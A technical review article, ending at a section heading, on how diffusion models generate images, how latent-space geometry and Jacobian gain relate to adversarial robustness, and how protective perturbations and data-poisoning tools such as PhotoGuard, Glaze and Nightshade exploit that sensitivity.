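# Adversarial robustness of diffusion models and the geometry of their latent spaces

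## How a diffusion model turns noise into an image, and where small changes can enter

A diffusion model produces images by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, two of the text-to-image systems that made the technique famous in 2022, both work this way. Like other neural networks, diffusion models can react strongly to changes too small for a person to notice. A slight change to the starting noise may produce a visibly different picture, and an editing model may turn a photograph with imperceptibly altered pixels into a grey smear. *Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to withstand such changes when someone chooses them deliberately. The *geometry of the latent space* is the way distances and directions among the model's internal codes correspond to distances and directions among images. Whether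 a model with tidy geometry is also robust depends a good deal on where the change enters.

### Adding noise and removing it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version of the method on which most later work builds. It begins with a fixed recipe for ruining an image. Take a clean image $x_0$, written as a long list of pixel values, and a list $\epsilon$ of the same length, filled with independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The noisy image at step $t$ is

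$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step, $T$. Ho and colleagues used 1000 steps, and under their schedule the factor multiplying the image is about 0.006 at step $T$, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise.

The network, or *denoiser*, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, averaged over images, steps and noise draws. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since one can solve the noising formula for $x_0$:

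$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

At high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same $x_t$, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, which is blurry. The *sampler*, the procedure that turns pure noise into an image, therefore moves only a short way towards this estimate before it applies the denoiser again.

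In the original sampler each step also adds a little fresh noise, so one starting point can lead to many images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the fresh noise can go, with no retraining. A step of their deterministic sampler, DDIM, is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The first term is the estimated clean image, scaled for the next noise level; the second adds back the estimated noise in the smaller amount that level requires. (Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for what Ho and colleagues call $\bar\alpha_t$.) The right-hand side is determined by $x_t$, so the whole chain is a deterministic function from starting noise to image, and we can measure how much the image changes when the starting noise changes. With the random sampler, this measurement makes sense only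 if we also hold every later noise draw fixed. Song and colleagues found that the same $x_T$ gives images with much the same high-level content at 20 steps as at 1000, so the starting noise works as a code for the image.

*DDIM inversion* runs the same arithmetic in the other direction, from an image up to noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

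People who edit photographs use inversion to find a starting noise from which the sampler would rebuild the photograph, then change something and run the sampler again. The result is approximate. Undoing a sampling step exactly requires the noise estimate at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is the point being sought, so the formula uses the estimate at $x_t$ instead. The difference hardly matters over short steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1000, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Inversion is less reliable with large text-to-image models. *Smooth Diffusion* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which plain inversion gets colours and orientations wrong and reconstructs a computer mouse as the animal.

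### Three spaces that papers call "latent"

Denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space. They first train an *encoder* $\mathcal E$, which turns an image $x$ into a smaller array $z=\mathcal E(x)$, and a *decoder*, which turns $z$ back into pixels. Then they train the denoiser on noisy versions of $z$, with the same loss as before. A downsampling factor of 8 turns a 512-by-512 image into a grid of 64 by 64 positions. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise of that size, and the decoder runs once at the end. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and *cross-attention* layers inside the denoiser mix those vectors into the features at each position of the grid. Stable Diffusion is a model of this type.

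"Latent space" can mean at least three things. Guo and colleagues use it for the *noise space*, the space of starting vectors $x_T$. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Hahm, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to the noisy images at every step. These vectors are the same size as whatever the model denoises, so they don't compress it. In a latent diffusion model, the phrase can also mean the *image latents*, the encoder's codes $z$.

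The remaining sense refers to the activations inside the denoiser. Most denoisers in this literature are U-Nets, networks that narrow towards the middle and widen again, with skip connections that carry detail straight across. In 2022 Kwon, Jeong and Uh found that adding an offset to the activations at the narrowest point during sampling changes the picture's content in a controlled way, such as adding a smile. They named the space of these *bottleneck features* h-space. The same offset has a similar effect on different images, and a larger offset gives a stronger edit. But h-space does not fully determine the picture. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the bottleneck features of two faces while keeping the starting noise and all later noise draws fixed. This swapped high-level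 attributes, such as gender, but left the backgrounds in place.

All these spaces remain in use, sometimes within a single method. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), on style transfer, runs a latent diffusion model on image latents and steers it through h-space, where works cluster by artist and the clusters stay separate as noise increases. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on edits in h-space that rely on DDIM inversion. The claim that a model "has a smooth latent space" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which space it refers to.

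It also matters which map they measured:

- **noise to image**: the full sampler, followed by the decoder if there is one;
- **image to latent code**: the encoder;
- **noisy latent to denoised estimate**: one application of the denoiser, from $x_t$ to $\hat x_0(x_t)$.

The sampler applies the denoiser many times, so evidence about one denoising step is relevant to the map from noise to image, though errors can accumulate across steps. The encoder is a separate network that isn't used when generating an image from text alone, and findings about the denoiser and sampler don't guarantee anything about it.

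### Who controls each input

Image-editing systems run the supplied photograph through the encoder, add noise up to some intermediate level, denoise under the guidance of a prompt and decode the result. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) distinguishes models that vary a whole image from inpainting models, which also take a mask and repaint only the area it leaves open. *Fine-tuning* means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images, such as one painter's work. Who can alter each input differs between these uses.

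| Input | Generating from a prompt | Editing an image | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The user, through the random seed, or the service that draws it | The user or the service, which mixes noise into the image latent | The trainer, whose code draws new noise for each example |
| Input image | None | The person editing, and before that whoever published the image | The images are the training data |
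| Intermediate noisy latent | Whoever runs the sampler | Whoever runs the sampler | Whoever runs the training code |
| Text prompt | The user | The user | Whoever writes the captions |
| Training data | The developer, and the people whose published images the developer collected | The same people | The trainer, and the people who made or published the images |

An outsider who cannot run the sampler cannot directly change an intermediate latent, but a change to the input image still reaches it through the encoder. Outsiders have most often altered images before publishing them, because this requires no access to the machine that will later process them. Prompts can also be attacked, for example by appending meaningless characters, but text is made of discrete symbols, so a "small change" to it has no obvious measure, and such attacks have little to do with the geometry of images.

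### Gain

Suppose a map takes in two numbers and gives out two numbers, and near some input its *Jacobian*, the matrix of its first derivatives, is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A small input change $v$ then produces the output change $Jv$. The *gain* is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, and it depends on the direction of $v$. Per unit of input, a change along the first axis gives $(3,4)$ and a change along the second gives $(0,5)$. Both have length 5, so the gain along each axis is 5. Along the diagonal $(1,1)$ the gain is $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.7$, and along $(1,-1)$ it is $\sqrt5\approx 2.2$. These last two gains are the *singular values* of $J$, and no direction has a gain above the larger or below the smaller. The larger one is the *worst-case gain*.

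In two dimensions, a change in a random direction does nearly as much damage as one in the worst direction, but with many inputs it can do far less. Suppose a map with 10,000 inputs has gain 100 in one direction and gain 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. A random change then has a typical gain of about 1.4, so someone who tests the map with random noise will probably never notice the direction with gain 100, while an attacker who can compute derivatives will find it immediately.

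Papers use *smooth* to mean either low gain or even gain, where the singular values are close together. If the singular values all equal the same constant at every input, the map is a *scaled isometry*, which preserves angles and, for small changes, multiplies every distance by the same factor. That factor may be 1 or 1000, so a scaled isometry can be extremely sensitive.

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, the Jacobian $J$ of the map from noise to image has 196,608 rows and columns, or almost 39 billion entries. Its largest singular values can be found without storing it, because automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by $J^{\top}J$ directly. Haas and colleagues used this method on the smaller map from bottleneck features to the noise estimate, repeating the multiplication until a trial direction settled on the one with the largest gain. In a model of faces, some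 of the directions they found opened or closed the eyes or the mouth. Small random offsets in the same space barely altered the picture, and large ones spoiled it.

*Disentanglement* means that one latent direction changes one attribute, such as whether the mouth is open, and leaves the others alone. Hahm and colleagues illustrate a lack of disentanglement with a path through noise space between two portraits of men that passes through a portrait of a woman. Gain measures how much the picture changes, regardless of which attributes change, so a model can do well on disentanglement and badly on gain, or the reverse.

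### Changes chosen on purpose

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small input change that someone has chosen so as to cause a large or harmful change in the output. The standard treatment is by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. They begin by fixing a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, usually all those that move no pixel value by more than some $\varepsilon$. The attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), then repeats the update

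$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on the image with its correct label $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, $\eta$ is the length of the step, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set if it falls outside. PGD is related to the worst-case gain, but the gain describes infinitesimal changes by their overall length, while PGD takes finite steps under a limit on each pixel.

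Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses gradients alone would do much better. Their defence, *adversarial training*, puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

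The inner maximization finds a perturbation that causes a high loss for the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This training improved robustness but required larger models. The paper's best CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack with full access to the network.

A diffusion model has no correct label to get wrong, so the attacker has to decide what counts as damage. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, offer two answers, which they built into a tool called PhotoGuard. One uses PGD to bring the encoder's output close to a chosen target code $z_{\text{targ}}$, such as the code of a plain grey image:

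$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\mathcal E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2 .$$

The other version targets the entire editing pipeline instead of the encoder, and pushes the output toward a target picture instead of a target code. Computing gradients through every denoising step exhausted the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so this version computes them through only a few steps.

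They also compared random noise with a chosen perturbation of the same strength, as the 10,000-input example suggests. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they made 60 edits of altered photographs and compared them with the same edits of the originals. The average structural similarity (1 means identical) was 0.75 with random noise and 0.58 with the perturbation aimed at the encoder. The sample is small and the scores vary widely between pictures, but random noise left the edits looking almost unchanged, while the chosen perturbation left visible artefacts.

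### When the attacker owns the picture

In most security research the attacker is the one doing harm, but people who attack diffusion models are often protecting their own images. Salman and colleagues consider a person who posts a holiday photograph and does not want a stranger to download it and place the people in it in an invented scene. Before posting, the owner adds a perturbation that leaves the picture looking the same to a viewer but makes the stranger's edit unrealistic. This change is called a *protective perturbation*, though technically it is an attack on the model. The owner benefits from a fragile model, so any training that makes models robust to such perturbations also weakens the protection.

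A related worry among artists is that someone will fine-tune a model on their work and produce imitations. AdvDM and Mist counter this with perturbations that target both the encoder and the denoiser's noise estimates. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that both were designed to prevent the copying of art. People now also use them against malicious edits. Glaze, which a University of Chicago group released in 2023, serves the same purpose by altering a painting so that a model fine-tuned on it learns a different style from the one people see.

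PhotoGuard computes its perturbations from the model's gradients, so its user needs a copy of the model or a similar one. Companies that sell image editing as a service seldom release their models. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes protection against these closed commercial editors as a gap in earlier work and proposes a method for it.

Nightshade, a later tool from the Chicago group, attacks models through their training data. Its user publishes images that look normal and match their captions but carry perturbations that push their features towards another concept. A model trained on enough of these images draws, say, a cat when prompted for a dog. Security researchers call this *data poisoning*. The group says it aims to raise the cost of training on pictures without permission, so that developers have a reason to license them. Successful poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards,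 whereas a protective perturbation protects only the picture that carries it.

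## Measuring how strongly the output responds to a small change

Multiplying a map's Jacobian by a modest number of vectors is enough to find the map's average and worst-case gains without storing the full matrix.

### Average gain and worst-case gain

For a map $f$ at an input $x$, the gain along a direction $v$ of length 1 is the length of $Jv$. Automatic differentiation computes $Jv$ exactly, by carrying the small change through each operation of the map. One can also run the map twice and take the difference:

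$$Jv\approx\frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x)}{\delta}.$$

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use a finite difference because it needs only ordinary runs of the network. The step $\delta$ must be small enough to limit the error from the map's curvature, but large enough that rounding error doesn't dominate the result.

To estimate the average gain, draw many vectors $v$ with independent standard Gaussian entries and average $\|Jv\|^2$. The expected value is the sum of the squared singular values,

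$$\mathbb E\,\|Jv\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2 ,$$

so dividing by the number of inputs and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square gain.

The worst-case gain requires *power iteration*, the repeated multiplication that Haas and colleagues applied to bottleneck features:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $w=Jv$ and record its length, which is the gain along $v$.
3. Compute $J^{\top}w$ by backpropagation, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the new $v$.
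4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the recorded gain stops rising.

Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the map from noise to image, step 3 has to run backwards through every denoising step. This takes a lot of memory, which is why PhotoGuard used only a few denoising steps.

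The largest gain can be far higher than the root-mean-square gain. The map from the previous section has 10,000 inputs, with one singular value of 100 and 9,999 singular values of 1, so its largest gain is 100. The squared singular values add up to $100^2+9{,}999=19{,}999$, so the root-mean-square gain is only $\sqrt{19{,}999/10{,}000}\approx1.41$. Half of all random directions have a gain below 1.21, and only about one in a million has a gain above 5. A random direction typically has about 1% of its length along the sensitive direction. One round of power iteration multiplies that part by 10,000 relative to the rest, which is enough to bring the gain above 99.9.

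If the same total of 19,999 is spread evenly, every singular value equals 1.41. The root-mean-square gain is still 1.41, and the worst-case gain is now 1.41 too. Random probes give the same average for both maps, but an attacker who can compute derivatives can change the uneven map's output about 70 times as much with an input change of the same size.

Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below, and it converges more slowly when the largest singular values are close together. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) runs 15 iterations on a denoiser and describes the result as an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest gain between any two inputs. But a value measured at sampled inputs is a lower bound on that constant, because an unsampled input may be more sensitive.

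Graikos and colleagues multiply repeatedly by $J$ and leave out $J^{\top}$. This finds the worst-case gain when $J$ is symmetric, as it is for an ideal denoiser, but not in general. For the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ from the previous section, repeated multiplication by $J$ converges to the second axis, where the gain is 5, although the worst-case gain is 6.7. The Jacobian of the full map from noise to image need not be symmetric, so measuring the map's worst-case gain requires multiplying by both $J$ and $J^{\top}$.

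How strongly the output responds may depend on the direction of the change. Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, analyse flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to images. They assume that realistic images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel arrays. Under further assumptions about how training pairs noise with images, they prove that a small change pointing off the surface shrinks to nothing by the end of sampling, while a change along the surface approaches a finite, non-zero size. The gain would then be zero in most directions, but the theorem sets no upper limit on it in the others.

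*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a diffusion model of 64-by-64-pixel faces. Amplifying the starting noise along the map's 50 leading eigendirections produced visible artefacts, but altering it along the 200 least significant ones had almost no visible effect.

### Path and separability metrics

Papers on smooth latent spaces usually report summary metrics rather than singular values of the map from noise to image. Several of these metrics come from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that makes an image in one pass.

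*Perceptual path length* (PPL) comes from Karras, Laine and Aila, who introduced it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). It measures how fast the picture changes along a path between two random latent vectors. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t)),\,G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t+\epsilon))\big)\right],\qquad \epsilon=10^{-4}.$$

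Here $G$ is the generator, and the average runs over random pairs $z_1,z_2$ and random positions $t$ along the path. The distance $d$ is usually LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for the two pictures, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Slerp*, or spherical interpolation, follows an arc instead of a straight line. A noise vector with 196,608 entries almost always has a length within a few units of 443, but the midpoint of a straight line between two such vectors has a length of about 314, much shorter than the vectors the sampler normally receives.

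PPL is effectively an average squared gain over random directions. Two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so the direction along the arc between them is close to random. Squared feature differences grow with $\epsilon^2$, so dividing by $\epsilon^2$ leaves a squared gain. If the singular values in the 10,000-input example described the map from noise to LPIPS features, the even and uneven generators would have the same PPL.

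The score also depends on the setup. Hahm and colleagues compute LPIPS with a different recognition network from the one in the 2021 formula, so their values are not directly comparable with those for older GANs. The choice of latent space also affects the score. Karras and colleagues added a small network that converts $z$ into an intermediate code before generation. Using a single layer of this network and drawing paths between intermediate codes instead of noise vectors reduced path length from 283.5 to 219.9. Rounding errors can also distort the score, because dividing by $10^{-8}$ turns an error of one millionth in $d$ into 100 points of PPL.

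A follow-up paper, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), found that lower PPL tended to accompany better-looking images. It also warned against simply minimising PPL, because that would push the generator towards a degenerate solution with zero recall, meaning it reproduces none of the variety in the real data. PPL also does not measure disentanglement directly because, as *OOGAN* (2019) points out, it cannot show whether a smooth change mixes several attributes.

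*Interpolation standard deviation* (ISTD) measures whether the picture changes evenly along a path. Guo and colleagues draw 500 captions from a standard image collection and a pair of noise vectors for each. They generate 11 pictures per caption, two from the original noises and nine from mixtures of them, and take the standard deviation of the ten pixel distances between neighbouring pictures. ISTD is the average over the 500 captions, and Guo and colleagues call zero the ideal value. ISTD also depends on the overall amount of change, so a model whose pictures change half as much at every step has half the ISTD, though its transitions are no more even. Each step is a tenth of the path, a thousand times the PPL step, so a picture can change and change back between two neighbouring samples without affecting the score. Moving a striped shirt sideways by a few pixels may also increase the pixel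 distance more than changing the wearer's face does.

Hahm and colleagues apply three more metrics to a different map, the first half of the denoiser, which turns a noisy image into bottleneck features.

The *mean condition number* (MCN) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, averaged over images and noise draws. A value of 1 means that every direction has the same gain at a given input. The gain may still be 1 at one input and 100 at another, because each ratio refers to a single input. The smallest singular value is also an awkward thing to divide by. If the bottleneck holds fewer numbers than the noisy image, some directions have a gain of exactly zero, and the ratio is finite only if the calculation leaves them out. (Anyone who recomputes the metric should know that Hahm and colleagues' appendix misprints a relation: a singular value of $J$ is the square root of an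 eigenvalue of $J^{\top}J$, not its square.)

Hahm and colleagues compute the *variance of the Riemannian metric* (VoR) by taking the variance of each singular value across images and noise draws, then summing these variances. VoR is zero when each singular value is the same at every input, even if one is 100 and another is 1. It also depends on scale. Halving a network's bottleneck activations and doubling the weights applied to them divides VoR by four without changing the generated images.

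A single formula can cover both kinds of unevenness. With $\lambda_i(z)$ for the squared singular values at input $z$ and $\bar\lambda$ for their average over all directions and inputs, the distortion measure in *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) is in essence

$$\mathbb E_z\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\lambda_i(z)}{\bar\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

This measure does not change with overall scale, and it is zero only for a scaled isometry. Per direction, it is about 2,500 for the uneven map with 10,000 inputs and zero for the even one. One can estimate it by multiplying random probes by $J^{\top}J$ instead of by $J$ alone. The extra multiplication by $J^{\top}$ completes one round of power iteration, so the estimate picks up a direction that ordinary random probes miss.

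*Mean relative trajectory length* (mRTL) measures how close an arc between two noise vectors comes to mapping to a straight line in the bottleneck feature space. For each pair, it divides the length of the path through feature space by the straight-line distance between its ends, then averages over pairs and sampling steps. A straight path scores 1, even if the features change very little along most of the arc and then change abruptly, because the score depends only on the path's shape. A map that copied the noise unchanged would score about 1.11, the length of a quarter-circle divided by its chord, so the network must flatten the arc to score 1.

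*Linear separability* measures how well a flat boundary in the latent space can divide faces by an attribute such as gender. Hahm and colleagues generate 2,000 faces, label them with a classifier trained on 40 attributes, and keep the 1,000 with the most confident labels. For each attribute, a simpler classifier then tries to predict the label from the latent vector. The score is $\exp\big(\sum_i H(Y_i\mid X_i)\big)$, where $H(Y_i\mid X_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y_i$ given the prediction $X_i$. Perfect prediction gives 1. However, two attributes could share the same boundary, and both would then be perfectly separable even though crossing it changed both at once. Dropping the uncertain faces also makes prediction easier, as does one of the simpler classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries.

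Two deliberately useless maps show the limits of all six metrics. One gives the same output for every input, and the other multiplies its input by 1,000.

| Metric | Best score | Output never changes | Input multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 0 | 0 | Very high |
| ISTD | 0 | 0 | 0, with evenly spaced inputs |
| Mean condition number | 1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Variance of the metric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
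| Mean relative trajectory length | 1 | Undefined | 1.11, as at gain 1 |
| Linear separability | 1 | 1 | Depends only on the labels |

Four of the six metrics give the constant map a perfect score, so papers report them alongside FID, which a constant output would make much worse. Only PPL responds to the thousandfold gain, and none of the six measures the worst-case gain of the map from noise to image. The mean condition number comes closest, but it includes the largest singular value only as a ratio to the smallest, and it covers only the first half of the denoiser. Good scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who searches for the worst direction.

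### Why an ambiguous input is a sensitive one

For one of the three maps, from noisy latent to denoised estimate, there is an exact formula for what the Jacobian ought to be. An ideal denoiser returns the average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, write those probabilities in a form that makes the derivative easy. In the notation of the previous section, with $q(x_0)$ for the probability density of clean images,

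$$p(x_0\mid x_t)\;\propto\; q(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t^{\top}x_0-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\|x_0\|^2\right).$$

Call the right-hand side the weight $W$ of the candidate image $x_0$. The ideal estimate is the weighted average $\int x_0W\,dx_0\,/\int W\,dx_0$. The noisy image $x_t$ appears only in the first term of the exponent, so differentiating $W$ with respect to $x_t$ multiplies it by $\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$. Applying the quotient rule to the weighted average gives

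$$J=\frac{\partial\hat x_0}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big(\mathbb E[x_0x_0^{\top}\mid x_t]-\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]\,\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]^{\top}\Big)=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t).$$

The last factor is the *posterior covariance*, which describes how much, and in which directions, the candidate images differ from one another given $x_t$. A small change in the noisy image makes some candidates more probable and others less. The estimate is the average of the candidates, so it hardly moves if they are all alike, but it can move a long way if half of them show an open mouth and half a closed one.

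The smallest case has one pixel, whose clean value is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The ideal estimate is then $\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$. At $x_t=0$ both values are equally likely, and with $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ the gain is about 9.5. At $x_t=0.95$, where $+1$ is almost certain, the gain is below one millionth. Only about 0.3% of noisy inputs at this noise level fall within 0.1 of zero, so an average over typical inputs would largely miss the sensitive region. A thorough search for the worst case therefore has to vary the input as well as the direction of the change.

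The same example shows why a large gain does not guarantee large damage. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$ the gain at zero is almost 100, but the estimate always stays between $-1$ and $1$. Moving the input from zero by 0.1 therefore moves the output by 1, an effective gain of only 10. The Jacobian indicates where to look for weaknesses, and PGD with a realistic limit on perturbation size measures how much damage an attacker can do.

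Noise level affects the two factors in opposite ways. At the last step of Ho and colleagues' schedule, almost any clean image could have produced $x_t$, so the covariance is large, but the factor in front of it is only about 0.006. As the noise vanishes, that factor grows without limit while the covariance shrinks, because fewer clean images remain plausible. Which factor has the larger effect at a given step depends on the data.

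Ambiguity also determines the denoiser's error. *EigenScore* (2025) shows that the ideal denoiser's expected squared error is the sum of the posterior variances over all directions. By the formula above, this is proportional to the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. So at a fixed noise level, an ideal denoiser's total response is strongest on the images where its expected error is largest. Manor and Michaeli use the relationship between the posterior covariance and the Jacobian in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023). They apply a form of power iteration to a denoiser to find the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain, without storing the covariance.

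A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* describes tests of how far a real denoiser departs from these two properties. If the symmetric part of $J$ has a negative eigenvalue, no set of candidate images could produce that Jacobian. The entries of $J$ still measure sensitivity, whether or not the network is ideal. For example, each row adds up to the response of one output pixel when the whole input becomes slightly brighter, as noted in *JaRS* (2026), which uses Jacobians to locate memorised training images.

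Graikos and colleagues found that better denoisers had a higher gain. They compared three models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: a small transformer, a much larger one, and the larger one with an improved training method. For each model, they estimated the ten leading eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian on 100 images at each of 19 noise levels. The models with better FID had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps of sampling, but their denoising errors were too similar to distinguish the models.

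The result comes from only three models, but it makes sense because a given data set has only one ideal denoiser, so models with different Jacobians cannot all be ideal. Graikos and colleagues suggest that the small model produces similar pictures from all the noisy inputs in a neighbourhood, while the better models distinguish between them. Image quality improved when they adjusted the Jacobian during training, either to strengthen the response along the leading directions or to suppress the response to irrelevant ones. Some of a good denoiser's sensitivity exists because the image is ambiguous, and training the model to remove that sensitivity would make its estimate wrong.

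### The pullback metric and its limits

Another way to describe sensitivity is to change how one measures distance in the noise space. The *pullback metric* of a deterministic sampler is the matrix

$$G(x_T)=J^{\top}J,\qquad J=\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T},$$

and it assigns to a small step $dx_T$ the squared length $dx_T^{\top}G\,dx_T$, which equals the squared change in the image. A step is long if it changes the picture a lot, however short it looks in the noise space. The eigenvalues of $G$ are the squared gains. Adding up small steps gives the length of a whole path, and the shortest path between two points is a *geodesic*.

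Karczewski and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic diffusion sampler, every geodesic between two images decodes to a cross-fade, in which one picture grows fainter as the other appears. The pullback length of a path through noise space is the ordinary length, in pixel space, of the sequence of images it generates. The shortest sequence between two images is the straight line $(1-s)x^a+s\,x^b$, which is a cross-fade. An exact deterministic sampler is invertible, so every array of pixels has its own starting noise, and some path through noise space generates exactly this line. Whatever the model has learned about realistic images, geodesics therefore do not provide the natural transitions researchers had hoped for, with every intermediate picture realistic.

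A diffusion model's geodesics can pass through the half-transparent images of a cross-fade because the noise has as many dimensions as the image. A variational autoencoder, a generator with a compressed latent space, usually cannot produce such images, so its geodesics must pass through images it can produce. Using an intermediate noisy image $x_t$ as the diffusion model's latent space does not help, because $x_t$ has the same number of dimensions.

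Karczewski and colleagues conclude that the pullback metric carries no meaningful geometric information in this setting. Their proof supports this for long paths, but it does not affect the local use of the matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is still the square of the worst-case gain. The proof also relies on measuring image distance pixel by pixel. Hahm and colleagues instead measure distance between bottleneck features, and under that measure a cross-fade need not be the shortest path.

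Their alternative starts from the random sampler, which can turn a noisy image $x_t$ into many different clean images, with distribution $p(x_0\mid x_t)$. The *Fisher–Rao metric* measures how much this distribution changes when $x_t$ changes. It fails at pure noise, because every $x_T$ leads to nearly the same distribution and all distances are about zero. So Karczewski and colleagues treat the noise level as an extra coordinate and measure distances between pairs $(x_t,t)$, in a space they call *spacetime*. A path in spacetime can move to a noisier level, travel there and come back.

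The probabilities $p(x_0\mid x_t)$ have the mathematical form of an *exponential family*, and this makes lengths cheap to compute. Each point has two lists of numbers,

$$\eta=\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t,\;-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right),\qquad \mu=\Big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t],\;\mathbb E\big[\|x_0\|^2\mid x_t\big]\Big),$$

and the squared length of a short step is approximately the inner product of the change in $\eta$ with the change in $\mu$. The denoiser supplies $\mu$ at the price of one Jacobian-vector product per point, with no need to run the sampler. At a fixed noise level, the metric reduces to

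$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t),$$

which is the ideal denoiser's Jacobian multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. Distances in spacetime are therefore long where the clean image is ambiguous.

The *Diffusion Edit Distance* between two clean images is the length of the shortest spacetime path between them. The path adds just enough noise to erase what is specific to one image, then removes noise to bring in what is specific to the other. The distance does not match human judgements of similarity. On 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, its correlation was about −7% with LPIPS and 53% with structural similarity. It is also much slower to compute than either, and becomes numerically unstable between nearly clean images, where it tends to infinity. The method's strongest numerical results are on molecules. For a small peptide, it found routes between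 two stable shapes whose highest energy averaged 37.4, close to the theoretical minimum of 36.4 and below the 42.5 of the best competing method. Karczewski and colleagues did not test the metric against adversarial perturbations.

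## Finding which component an attack exploits

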